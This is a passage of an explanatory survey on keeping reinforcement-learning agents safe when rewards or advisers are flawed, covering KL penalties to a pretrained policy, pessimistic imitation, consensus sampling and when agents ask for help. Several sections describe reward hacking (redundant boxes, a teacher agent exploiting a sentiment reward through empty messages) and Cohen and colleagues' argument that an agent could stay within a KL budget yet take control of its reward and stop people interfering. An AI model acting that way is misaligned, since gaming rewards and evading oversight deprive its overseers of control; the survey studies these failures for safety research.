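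Replacing the judge with a fixed rule doesn't always prevent exploitation either. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a VLM for drawing boxes around objects in a picture, using a formula that measured accuracy against the correct boxes. The model still hacked the reward by drawing redundant boxes, and adding a penalty for them improved performance. If a picture contains two objects and the model draws eight boxes, the penalty cuts its accuracy reward to a quarter. The researchers could fix the formula once they had seen how the model exploited it. A foundation model's judgement is harder to correct, because nobody can tell from its parameters which other failures it would reward.

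## Whether staying close to the pretrained model keeps an agent safe

If a reward can't be trusted, a developer can limit how far training moves the agent from where it started. The usual method is to keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model, called the base policy, and penalise the agent for behaving differently from it. The agent then maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the agent's policy, π₀ is the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence compares how likely each output y is under the two policies:

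KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

It is zero if the agent hasn't changed, and its unit is the nat. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the policy that maximises this objective:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

Suppose the base policy gives a good answer 10% of the time and a poor one otherwise, with rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy gives the good answer 45% of the time if β is 0.5 and 94% of the time if β is 0.2. As with Recap, an answer that the base policy never gives still has zero probability, whatever its reward. That was a drawback for Recap, but here it is the main argument for the penalty, because the agent can't learn to do something terrible that the base policy never does.

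Other ways of measuring the change don't have this property. Total variation distance, for example, is the amount of probability that moves from some outputs to others. An agent with a limit of 5% could take the action with the highest reward 5% of the time, even if the base policy never takes it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that under such a limit only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, which is the worst possible result if the reward is flawed. They consider KL divergence the better safeguard, but argue that it fails when the base policy only imitates somebody trustworthy.

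### The price of an unlikely action

A language model gives almost every output some probability, so in practice the agent can usually still behave in unlikely ways, though this increases its KL divergence from the base policy. If the base policy does something with probability p, an agent that always does it, and otherwise acts like the base policy, has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from that policy.

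| Chance under the base policy | Cost of making it certain |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 nats |
| 1 in 22,000 | 10 nats |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in 485 million | 20 nats |

The KL divergence needed to make a behaviour certain rises slowly as the behaviour becomes less likely under the base policy, because it depends on the logarithm of the probability. In the key-and-door task, an agent that acts at random opens the door once in 60 million attempts, so learning to open it every time requires a divergence of 17.9 nats. A limit that permits this also permits any harmful behaviour that is equally unlikely under the base policy.

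An agent that does something harmful only occasionally has a much smaller KL divergence from the pretrained model than one that does so every time. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million action to one in ten adds only about 1.1 nats, because the KL divergence is an average and the nine in ten cases where the agent does something else add nothing to it.

### The imitator and the person it imitates

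The "I" in the title of Cohen and colleagues' paper is a trusted person whose behaviour the base policy has learned to predict. Good training makes KL(person ‖ base policy) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent ‖ base policy) small. This doesn't guarantee that the agent is close to the person. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so KL(agent ‖ person) can be infinite even when the other two are small.

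Cohen and colleagues show this with an example that amounts to three coins: a trusted coin, an imitator and an agent. The trusted coin always lands tails. The imitator has learned this almost perfectly and gives heads a probability of 1%, so KL(trusted coin ‖ imitator) is only about 0.01 nats. The agent copies the imitator exactly, so KL(agent ‖ imitator) is zero. But KL(agent ‖ trusted coin) is infinite, because the agent lands heads 1% of the time and the trusted coin never does.

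More data would reduce that 1%, but not to zero, because no number of tails proves that heads is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, gives heads a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n tails in a row. An agent that wanted to land heads every time would diverge from that prediction by 6.9 nats after a thousand tails and by only twice as much, 13.8 nats, after a million.

### Waiting for something new

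An observer can learn something about the next coin toss from past ones, but the main theorem covers situations that have never occurred before, where the data may provide no evidence of what the trusted person would do.

The theorem uses an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction. This imitator treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the person chooses actions. A program of n bits gets a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simple explanations count for more, and programs gain weight when they predict the person's actions well. Suppose E is an event that has never happened. The proof then goes roughly like this:

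1. Take any program that predicts the person's behaviour.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts whatever actions earn a nearly maximal reward.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe E, the reward function and a number that sets the target reward, plus some fixed code for finding the actions.
4. The starting weight of the second program is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
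5. The two programs agree on everything before E, so no data from that period can change this ratio.
6. The same is true of every program the imitator considers. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least 2^−Δ to the idea that the person will now start maximising the reward.

The agent can do this with a KL divergence from the base policy of at most Δ · ln 2, or about 0.69Δ nats. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies, which gives a looser but still valid limit.) This limit covers the total divergence, however long the agent goes on maximising the reward, and doesn't depend on how carefully the person would have behaved. The agent can also imitate the base policy until E happens, which adds no divergence, and leave all the divergence it is allowed for that moment.

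How worrying this is depends on the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues say the fixed code is short, but even 100 characters of code is 800 bits, or about 555 nats. A developer who set a lifetime limit of 20 nats wouldn't need to worry about a Δ of that size, although the theorem gives only an upper bound and the true figure could be much lower. In practice, developers tend to penalise divergence from the pretrained model at each token (a word or part of a word) and set no lifetime limit. An agent that diverged by a hundredth of a nat per token would reach 555 nats in about 55,000 tokens, which is not a lot of text for an agent that works all day.

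More training data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the next new event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of a new event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the passage of time, since reaching a given step is itself an event, and "step one trillion" takes hardly any more bits to describe than "step one million".

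This part of the argument has limited practical use because the proof doesn't limit how long the agent would have to wait for a new event, and someone may switch the agent off long before then. Cohen and colleagues also point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets. I find this a more convincing reason to expect new events, at least for agents that work in the open world rather than on a small grid.

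The theorem also shows only that a policy can earn a nearly maximal reward while staying close to the pretrained model. This is dangerous only if earning that reward requires harmful behaviour and the agent is capable enough to find such a policy. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that takes control of its own reward and stops people from interfering.

### A teacher who says nothing

To test whether something similar happens with a real language model, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model from December 2023 whose base version was trained only to predict text. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small sentiment model gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

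The base policy was Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a good setting. A weak penalty no longer restrained the agent once it had found a strategy with a high reward, and a strong one kept it from learning. They therefore built a limit into the agent's network, which blended its own choice of token with Mixtral's to keep the total divergence from Mixtral within a budget for the whole conversation. Three agents had a budget of 20 nats and four had a budget of 10. The team discarded one of those four because it hadn't learned to earn much reward.

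The agents learned to send empty messages. When the teacher's message was empty, the student's reply often was too, and the sentiment model scored an empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty replies take up little space, so many fit into one conversation. Thirty empty replies earn 15, for example, while ten positive replies earn at most 10.

With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget early on to establish this silence. Maintaining it then took little of the budget, because Mixtral already predicted that the pattern would continue. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent, but it still used nearly all of it trying.

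Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that each side won.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11% to 89% | 4% to 96% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15% to 85% | 29% to 71% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% to 82% | 14% to 86% |

The agent with more freedom to pursue the reward was the worse teacher in each comparison. Doubling the length of the conversation with the same total budget halved the nats per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total divergence, not the divergence per token.

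They also argue that the agent had moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats can make a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent after a student says "I didn't want to bother you." Their guess is reasonable, but nobody measured it, and Mixtral didn't learn only from real lessons. Its training text presumably included blank forms and broken transcripts too.

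The experiment supports most of the theory's reasoning. An imitator assigns some probability to actions the person wouldn't take, especially simple ones, and reinforcement learning can find and amplify them. The experiment doesn't test the claim that nearly reward-maximising policies are simple because a short program can search for them. Silence is simple for a different reason, and it was a good strategy only because of how this reward worked. The agent was also far too weak to plan around an unprecedented event.

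In the online discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, the opening post suggests that keeping policy changes small makes an agent less likely to achieve its goal in some bizarre way, such as blowing up a burning building to get somebody out of it. A reply objects that the KL term mostly keeps individual sentences natural, so a model could still write beautiful paragraphs that end in a plan to cheat. Mixtral's silent teacher fits the objection fairly well, since most of what it did was probable under the base policy once the first few replies set the pattern.

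### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, described in an earlier paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The pessimistic imitator keeps only the plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help.

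For example, an imitator of a programmer might have three hypotheses, A, B and C, with weights of 70%, 25% and 5%. It ranks them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and those ranked above it. With α at 0.1, it keeps A and B and drops C.

| Action | A (70%) | B (25%) | C (5%) | Ordinary imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
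| Edit the file | 80% | 50% | 0% | 68.5% | 50% |
| Run the tests | 20% | 40% | 0% | 24% | 20% |
| Delete the file | 0% | 10% | 100% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | | | 30% |

An agent allowed a KL divergence of 2.6 nats from the ordinary imitator could delete the file every time, whereas any finite limit on its divergence from the pessimistic imitator would prevent it from ever deleting the file.

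The guarantee is simple once the true hypothesis is in the plausible set. The pessimistic imitator then never gives an action more probability than the real person does, so

KL(agent ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ person)

and an agent within 10 nats of the imitator is within 10 nats of the person too. The true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times its starting weight. If that weight is one in a million and δ is 1%, α has to be below one in 100 million. Nobody knows the starting weight of the true hypothesis, so the designer has to estimate it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* suggests setting α a few orders of magnitude below the estimate.

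A small α can stop the imitator from acting. If α were 0.01 in the example, the imitator would also keep hypothesis C. Every action would then have a minimum of zero, so the imitator would only ask for help. The agent would also need the option of refusing to act, since no action would fit its budget.

One result limits this problem over time. If you cube the probability that the imitator asks for help at each step and add up the cubes forever, the total is finite. A step with a 10% chance of asking adds 0.001, so the imitator can't keep asking that often forever. But the total may be very large, and somebody has to be available to answer.

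The bigger obstacle is that nobody can compute the pessimistic imitator, because it needs weights for an enormous number of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues therefore couldn't test it, so their evidence for the remedy is much weaker than their evidence for the problem.

Even a working version would limit what the agent can do. In the comments on a LessWrong post about the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader says the plan works until you want the AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another points out that people can recognise a cure for malaria even if it takes steps they would never have thought of. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this, and say their approach leads to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best possible. Silver and Sutton would presumably think this gives up too much performance.

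### Confidence in unfamiliar states

Training several networks and using the lowest probability any of them gives might approximate the pessimistic imitator. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the networks cover all the plausible hypotheses. An earlier study of robots supports their caution.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, looked at base policies that learn from a small number of demonstrations. In each state, such a policy usually gives a bell curve over movements, with a mean μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀ that a neural network predicts. If the agent's own curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

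KL = ln(σ₀ / σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − ½

The base policy's standard deviation, σ₀, should be large in states that the demonstrations don't cover, because the expert's actions there are unknown. Rudner and colleagues found that it shrank towards zero instead. If the agent's movement differs from the base policy's by 5 mm, the difference adds half a nat to the penalty when σ₀ is 5 mm, but 50 nats when σ₀ is 0.5 mm. The gradients that train the agent grow in the same way, so learning becomes unstable or the agent copies the base policy's bad guesses in states that the expert never visited.

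To confirm the cause, the team took a base policy whose mean movements earned 60% of the best possible return and changed only its standard deviation. The smaller they made it, the worse the agent learned. Setting a minimum standard deviation wasn't enough, because the penalty still pulled the agent towards bad guesses.

Their fix was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain further from its data. The team tested it on a simulated robot hand that had to open a door, with 25 demonstrations. The agent succeeded 90% of the time after 100,000 steps, about a quarter of what the best earlier method needed. In a further test on this task, every base policy had the same mean movements and differed only in its uncertainty. Agents reached nearly 100% success with the Gaussian process but at most 20% with the neural network methods, including groups of networks.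 In a simulated running task, one demonstration worked as well as 15.

These problems are small in scale, and the Gaussian process becomes slower to train as data accumulates. With 15,000 data points, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. It is hard to see how one could replace a model trained on much of the web.

Rudner and colleagues wanted the base policy to be uncertain in unfamiliar states so that the agent could explore there. Cohen and colleagues warn that an agent can exploit this uncertainty. When the base policy imitates a trusted person, the penalty for departing from it stops the agent from learning in new situations if the policy is confident, and barely constrains the agent if the policy is uncertain. Either way, the agent can't learn from the penalty what the trusted person would want.

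### Agreement between models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a more practical relative of the pessimistic imitator. It needs several models, of which at least s are safe, but nobody has to know which ones. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it and accepts that output with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities)

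where each model gives the output a probability. After R rejected outputs, the algorithm abstains. Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If one model gives an output a probability of 30% and the other two give it 0.001% each, the algorithm accepts it about once in 10,000 times, because it probably reflects something peculiar to the first model.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If each of those models has a risk of one in a million and R is 10, the risk is at most one in 100,000.

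Like the pessimistic imitator, the algorithm may refuse too often. With ten rounds, it abstains 11% of the time if each round has a 20% chance of producing an accepted output, and 90% of the time if that chance is 1%. Kalai and colleagues say that even harmless language models may overlap very little, because there are many ways to write the same answer. Robots or agents that choose from a short list of actions might overlap more. The guarantee also covers one prompt at a time and leaves out harm that builds up over several interactions, which matters a lot for an agent that acts thousands of times.

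### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL penalty can fail even if the base policy behaves exactly as the trusted person would. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows this for rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

Suppose the chance that a judge overrates one of the base policy's outputs by more than t is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs. An agent that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the base policy of about 0.08 nats. Errors above a million occur once in a trillion outputs. An agent that produces those once in 100,000 outputs also raises its average reward by at least 10, but with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. An agent can therefore reach an arbitrarily high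 average reward with almost no penalty, while its real performance stays the same as the base policy's.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty keeps improving real performance. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for language and found that both looked light-tailed, although they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have increased the divergence from the pretrained model by 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so this wasn't a useful way to exploit the reward model.

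This failure can't occur when the reward is bounded, as it is with a judge that gives only 0 or 1. The failure that Cohen and colleagues describe still can, because their theorem already assumes a total reward between 0 and 1.

### Whether developers still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models at the time were trained with a KL penalty. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025), repeats the claim. Some recipes published in 2025 and 2026 use the penalty and others don't.

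The penalty is still common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as part of the standard way to train a language model on human preferences. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, gives the penalty a weight of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on materials for catalysis, uses a penalty partly to prevent "exploitative outputs", and *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) also includes one. But *BFS-PO* (2026) notes that DAPO, a method for training reasoning models, removed it. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* says that some recent methods omit it to allow larger changes, while other researchers argue that a well-designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability. These are research papers, so they don't establish what the largest companies do with their own models.

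Some recipes also use a KL penalty to stabilize training. In one set of experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the agents start from scratch, so the penalty keeps each update close to the policy that collected the latest data rather than to a pretrained model. Training collapsed without the penalty when rewards were rare, but this result isn't evidence about whether staying close to a pretrained model keeps an agent safe.

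Tests of whether the penalty prevents reward hacking have had different results. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty helped a lot with an ordinary reward model, but the agent did better without it when the reward model was trained to give cautious scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with a judge that agents had learned to exploit. All four agents hacked the reward in much the same way as the agent trained without the penalty.

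The penalty can even do harm, because it also preserves the base policy's faults. Suppose the base policy gives a bad answer 1% of the time, with a reward of −1, while every other answer earns 0. With β at 0.5, the best policy under the penalty still gives the bad answer 0.14% of the time. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that, near the end of training, removing more bad outputs lowers the return once the penalty is included. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training alone had made reward hacking less common. A strong penalty cancelled this improvement and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%.

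None of these studies tests the theorem about unprecedented events, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication or rebuttal of the paper by Cohen and colleagues. A proper test would need an agent that can recognize a new situation and plan around it. It would also need a total budget for the agent's whole lifetime, which none of the recipes above appears to set.

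## Whether an agent can recognise bad advice before following it

Without a proven shield or a trustworthy imitator to limit the harm, an agent has to judge for itself when to trust its adviser. It must decide whether to ask, whether to act on the answer, and whether to hand the problem to a person. Asking unnecessarily wastes time and money, but a bad answer does harm only if the agent acts on it.

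An agent may learn in which situations advice tends to help before it learns what to do in them. This is a reply to sceptics, who can argue that telling good advice from bad requires knowing a task so well that the agent no longer needs advice.

### Signals that mislead

The most obvious signal of bad advice is the adviser's confidence. A model is calibrated if the attempts it rates at 80% succeed 80% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tested four vision-language-action models (VLAs) in simulation, using the average probability that each model gave to its chosen action tokens as an estimate of success. This estimate was most reliable about halfway through the task. Near the end, it could still be high after an irreversible mistake, because it measures the VLA's certainty about its next movement rather than about the outcome. Averaging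 the estimate over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%, but helped the other models less.

Good calibration isn't enough either. If a robot succeeds 90% of the time, a monitor that always reports 90% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which attempts will fail. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a monitor with three other methods. The monitor had the lowest calibration error of the four but did no better than chance at separating failures from successes.

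Asking an adviser the same question several times helps only if its errors are independent. If an adviser is right 70% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right 84% of the time. But if the adviser repeats the same answer, accuracy stays at 70% and the agreement makes wrong answers look certain. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, found scenarios in which an LLM missed the correct option in all 20 attempts, even with varied examples in the prompt.

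Unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to when advice is useful. An agent in a new corridor doesn't need advice if every plausible estimate favours walking forward, but its choice may matter most at a familiar spot in front of the locked door. A readable answer can still be wrong. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), an LLM planned 20 MiniGrid tasks. Every plan was readable, but on average they covered just over half of the correct subgoals.

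### Learning when to ask

Since a foundation model has no Q-values to show which states matter, some researchers have the agent learn when to ask. In *LaGR-SEQ* (2023), a second reinforcement learning agent gains reward when the LLM gives a good answer and loses reward when it gives a bad one. This second agent learns to query the LLM only in states where the answers tend to be good, but the designer has to supply a way to score each answer.

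Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Intelligent Interactions between an Agent and an LLM*, trained an asking policy on five MiniGrid tasks with a locked door. Their system, When2Ask, has an LLM choose subgoals such as "pick up the yellow key", which handwritten programs carry out. At each step, the asking policy either keeps the current plan or requests a new one. It maximises

task reward − λ · (requests that return the plan the agent already had)

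On the simplest task, When2Ask made about 4 queries per episode, compared with 26 when it asked at every step, and both approaches succeeded every time. With several coloured keys, it succeeded 83% of the time with about 3 queries, while asking at every step succeeded 49% of the time with 62 queries. But asking at random half the time succeeded 81% of the time with 24 queries, so learning when to ask mainly saved queries. The penalty applies to redundant advice, not wrong advice, so if the LLM replaces a good plan with a bad one, the asking policy can learn of the mistake only from the task reward.

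### Predicting what an answer is worth

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate what an answer would be worth before the agent pays for it. Their system predicts the answers the LLM might give, what the agent would do after each one, and the return that would follow. The agent asks only if

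predicted gain − error margin ≥ price

Suppose the agent expects a return of 0.50 from its own choice. The LLM has a 60% chance of suggesting an action worth 0.70, and otherwise suggests one that the agent would reject. The predicted gain from asking is therefore 0.6 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.12. If the error margin and the penalty for asking are both 0.05, the agent asks, because the gain minus the margin is 0.07, which exceeds the penalty. If the error margin is 0.10, the agent doesn't ask, because only 0.02 remains.

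The main test used two gridworld tasks from the BabyAI collection, in which the agent must go to an object named in an instruction. Two small LLMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, gave the advice. The table shows the smaller LLM's results, with average returns and total calls over 60 episodes, across 20 runs. Results with the larger one were similar.

| When the agent asks | GoToObj, return | GoToObj, calls | GoToLocal, return | GoToLocal, calls |
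|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| By predicted gain, no margin | 0.117 | 139 | 0.107 | 156 |
| By predicted gain, practical margin | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |
| By predicted gain, guaranteed margin | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |

Always asking did worse than never asking on both tasks, because poor suggestions kept overriding a policy that was improving. On GoToObj, the practical margin raised the return by about 0.03 over never asking and used over 97% fewer calls than always asking. On GoToLocal, it brought no measurable benefit, though the agent made about 60 calls.

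Even on GoToObj, the gain came mostly from using a little advice instead of a lot, so it doesn't show that the agent asked at the right moments. Shihab and colleagues tested a simple schedule that made the same number of calls early on, and it did about as well in every comparison. Making the calls at random times did clearly worse in only one of four comparisons. The gain was also concentrated early in learning, and after 500 episodes the remaining advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

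The margin with a formal guarantee was 2.14, more than any answer could be worth in these tasks, so the agent never asked. Most of that margin allows for chance variation in the calibration data, and this part shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sampled answers. If this part were the whole margin, reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 460 times as many answers.

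The practical margin was only about 0.002 on GoToObj. Across the two tasks, the margin covered the prediction error in 97% of test cases, but in only 47% of those with a positive predicted gain, the only cases where the agent might ask. Calibrating those cases separately raised their coverage to 85%, still below the 90% target.

The rule did better in an artificial task whose exact values were known. There it improved on never asking by 0.027 while asking about once every eight episodes, and it closed almost half of the gap to ideal advice. This suggests that the rule is sound and that the main difficulty is estimating the value of real advice.

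### Ask Your Advisor

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that timing can matter. Its system, ARIA, decides when an agent running on a cheap LLM should consult a stronger one. ARIA sorts decision points into 24 situations by the stage of the work (four options), whether the latest output contains an error (three options, including no output yet) and whether the agent has already received advice. It does not use the cheap model's confidence.

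ARIA learns from completed tasks. For each situation, it averages this score separately for the times it consulted and the times it didn't:

score = (1 if the task succeeded, 0 if not) − κ · (consultations from that point on)

Suppose the penalty for each consultation, κ, is 0.02, and that in some situation consulting once leads to success 50% of the time, while continuing without advice leads to success 40% of the time. After subtracting κ, consulting averages 0.48, which is higher than 0.40, so ARIA consults.

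The tests covered software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and customer service (τ²-bench). The table gives success rates, averaged over three runs on 40 or 50 test tasks.

| Who works, and when it consults | Software | Command line | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| Cheap model, at random moments | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
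| Cheap model, when the agent's own planner chooses | 29.3% | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| Cheap model, at every opportunity, up to four times | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| Cheap model, by a fixed rule | 41.3% | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| Cheap model, when ARIA chooses | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Strong model alone | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

ARIA cost less than half as much as using the strong model throughout. On the software tasks, it beat consulting at random times by 20 percentage points, with nearly the same number of consultations. The agent's own planner timed its requests for help poorly, consulting about once every two tasks and usually in the final third of the work.

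Timing may have mattered more here than in BabyAI because the adviser was much stronger than the agent and ARIA had already learned from similar tasks. On the command-line tasks, which varied most, ARIA did no better than the fixed rule. ARIA learns only where advice helps on average and never checks individual answers, so these results don't show that an agent can recognise a bad answer before following it.

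### Whether to act on the answer

Shihab and colleagues use a separate rule for acting. The agent keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each action, and may follow the advice only if

lower bound of the advised action ≥ highest upper bound of any action − ε

Suppose the advised action's value has bounds of 0.68 and 0.74, and no action has an upper bound above 0.76. With ε at 0.10, the advice passes because 0.68 is above 0.76 − 0.10 = 0.66. If the bounds are correct, the advised action is worth at most 0.08 less than the best action. The agent must also rate the advised action at least as highly as its own choice.

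This rule doesn't depend on the adviser's confidence, but it needs tight bounds. If the advised action could be worth anything from 0.50 to 0.90, it fails automatically, because the highest upper bound is then at least 0.90. Sceptics point out that an agent's bounds are widest early in training, when it needs advice most.

To test the rule, Shihab and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the LLM's answers. The agent accepted about 47% of the corrupted answers and 65% of the correct ones. If half of all answers are bad, the rule reduces the share of bad answers among those the agent follows only from 50% to 42%, which is weak evidence that the agent could recognise bad advice. With that much corruption, returns were slightly higher without the rule, because it also rejected about a third of the good advice.

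Agents also ignore good advice. An LLM judge classified the failures in the ARIA experiments, and Sowietzki and colleagues had people check a sample. In 58% of ARIA's failed software tasks, the main problem was that the cheap model did not act on relevant advice it had received.

### When to call a person

An agent that can't tell whether advice is good could ask a person. KnowNo, a system by Ren and colleagues, does this using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable probabilities into a set of options with a guaranteed chance of including the right one.

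An LLM proposes four next steps for a robot. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and reads off the probability that the LLM gives to each. Beforehand, the researchers collect calibration scenarios, label the correct option in each and compute

score = 1 − probability the LLM gave to the correct option

With 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, the method sorts the scores and takes the 341st smallest. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 401 possible ranks, so the chance that it is no higher than this cutoff is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. If the cutoff is 0.80, KnowNo keeps every option to which the LLM gives at least 20%, and this set includes the correct option at least 85% of the time. (In practice, Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cutoff to allow for an unlucky calibration set.)

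Suppose somebody asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the LLM gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives the plastic bowl 90%, only that option remains and the robot acts without asking.

The guarantee holds even if the LLM's probabilities are poor. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual LLM with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options on the list, KnowNo still chose correct plans 87% of the time. It asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%, so the worse adviser needed more human help but didn't cause more mistakes.

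But reaching a target success rate this way can take a lot of human help. When a real robot sorted toy food, KnowNo raised task success from 38% to 74%, against a target of 75%, and asked a person for help in 92% of trials. The guarantee also assumes that the LLM receives an accurate description of the scene, that the robot can carry out the chosen step and that the person answers correctly.

The agent also has to ask a useful question. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report that LLMs told to seek clarification either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method therefore rewards a question by how much the reply raises the probability of the correct answer.

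In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, Dagenais and David (2025) let human advisers state how uncertain they were and found that even uncertain advice helped the agent substantially. They argue that uncertain advice early in training can be more useful than certain advice later.

### Calibration while the agent is learning

Conformal prediction requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. Ren and colleagues point out that this requirement isn't met when a robot takes several steps, because each action affects what the robot faces next. They therefore calibrate on whole sequences in which every earlier step was correct, and score each sequence by the lowest probability the LLM gave to a correct step. A robot that has avoided mistakes so far because it received help faces the same kind of sequence.

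A reinforcement learning agent has no such protection, because it makes mistakes on purpose to explore and its policy keeps changing. In the key-and-door task, suppose the set of options includes the right action 95% of the time before the agent has the key, but only 50% of the time afterwards. An untrained agent rarely finds the key, so 90% of the calibration states might come from before it has the key. The set then includes the right action in 90.5% of calibration states. Once the agent learns to fetch the key and spends half its time in each part of the task, that figure falls to 72.5%, although neither the adviser nor the cutoff has changed.

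The BabyAI experiments had a related problem. Shihab and colleagues collected their calibration data with a frozen copy of the agent from the start of training, when advice almost never changed what it did. The error margin was therefore the same for both LLMs and gave little information about the cases where advice mattered.

Recalibrating during training would help, but someone would have to label the new cases. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples, so labelling that many after each of 100 rounds of training would take about 150 hours.

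Huang and colleagues' VLAConf is easier to recalibrate. It measures how familiar the VLA's internal representation of a situation is, given the stage of the task. A small network learns to predict a random list of +1s and −1s for each step of the successful demonstrations. If a situation occurs often, its random lists average out towards zero, so a large prediction indicates an unfamiliar situation. To convert this measure into a probability of success, VLAConf fits only two more numbers, using a small set of attempts labelled as successes or failures.

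On three sets of simulated tasks, VLAConf gave the failed attempt a lower chance of success than the successful one in about 88% of random pairs. It was also used to decide when a VLA should hand control briefly to an expert policy. With help in 10% of attempts, success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%, whereas help at random in 9% of attempts raised it only to 89.7%. Success was lower, at 92.0%, when the expert helped in 30% of attempts. The attempts to help were chosen after looking at complete recordings, so a robot that had to decide during the task might do worse.

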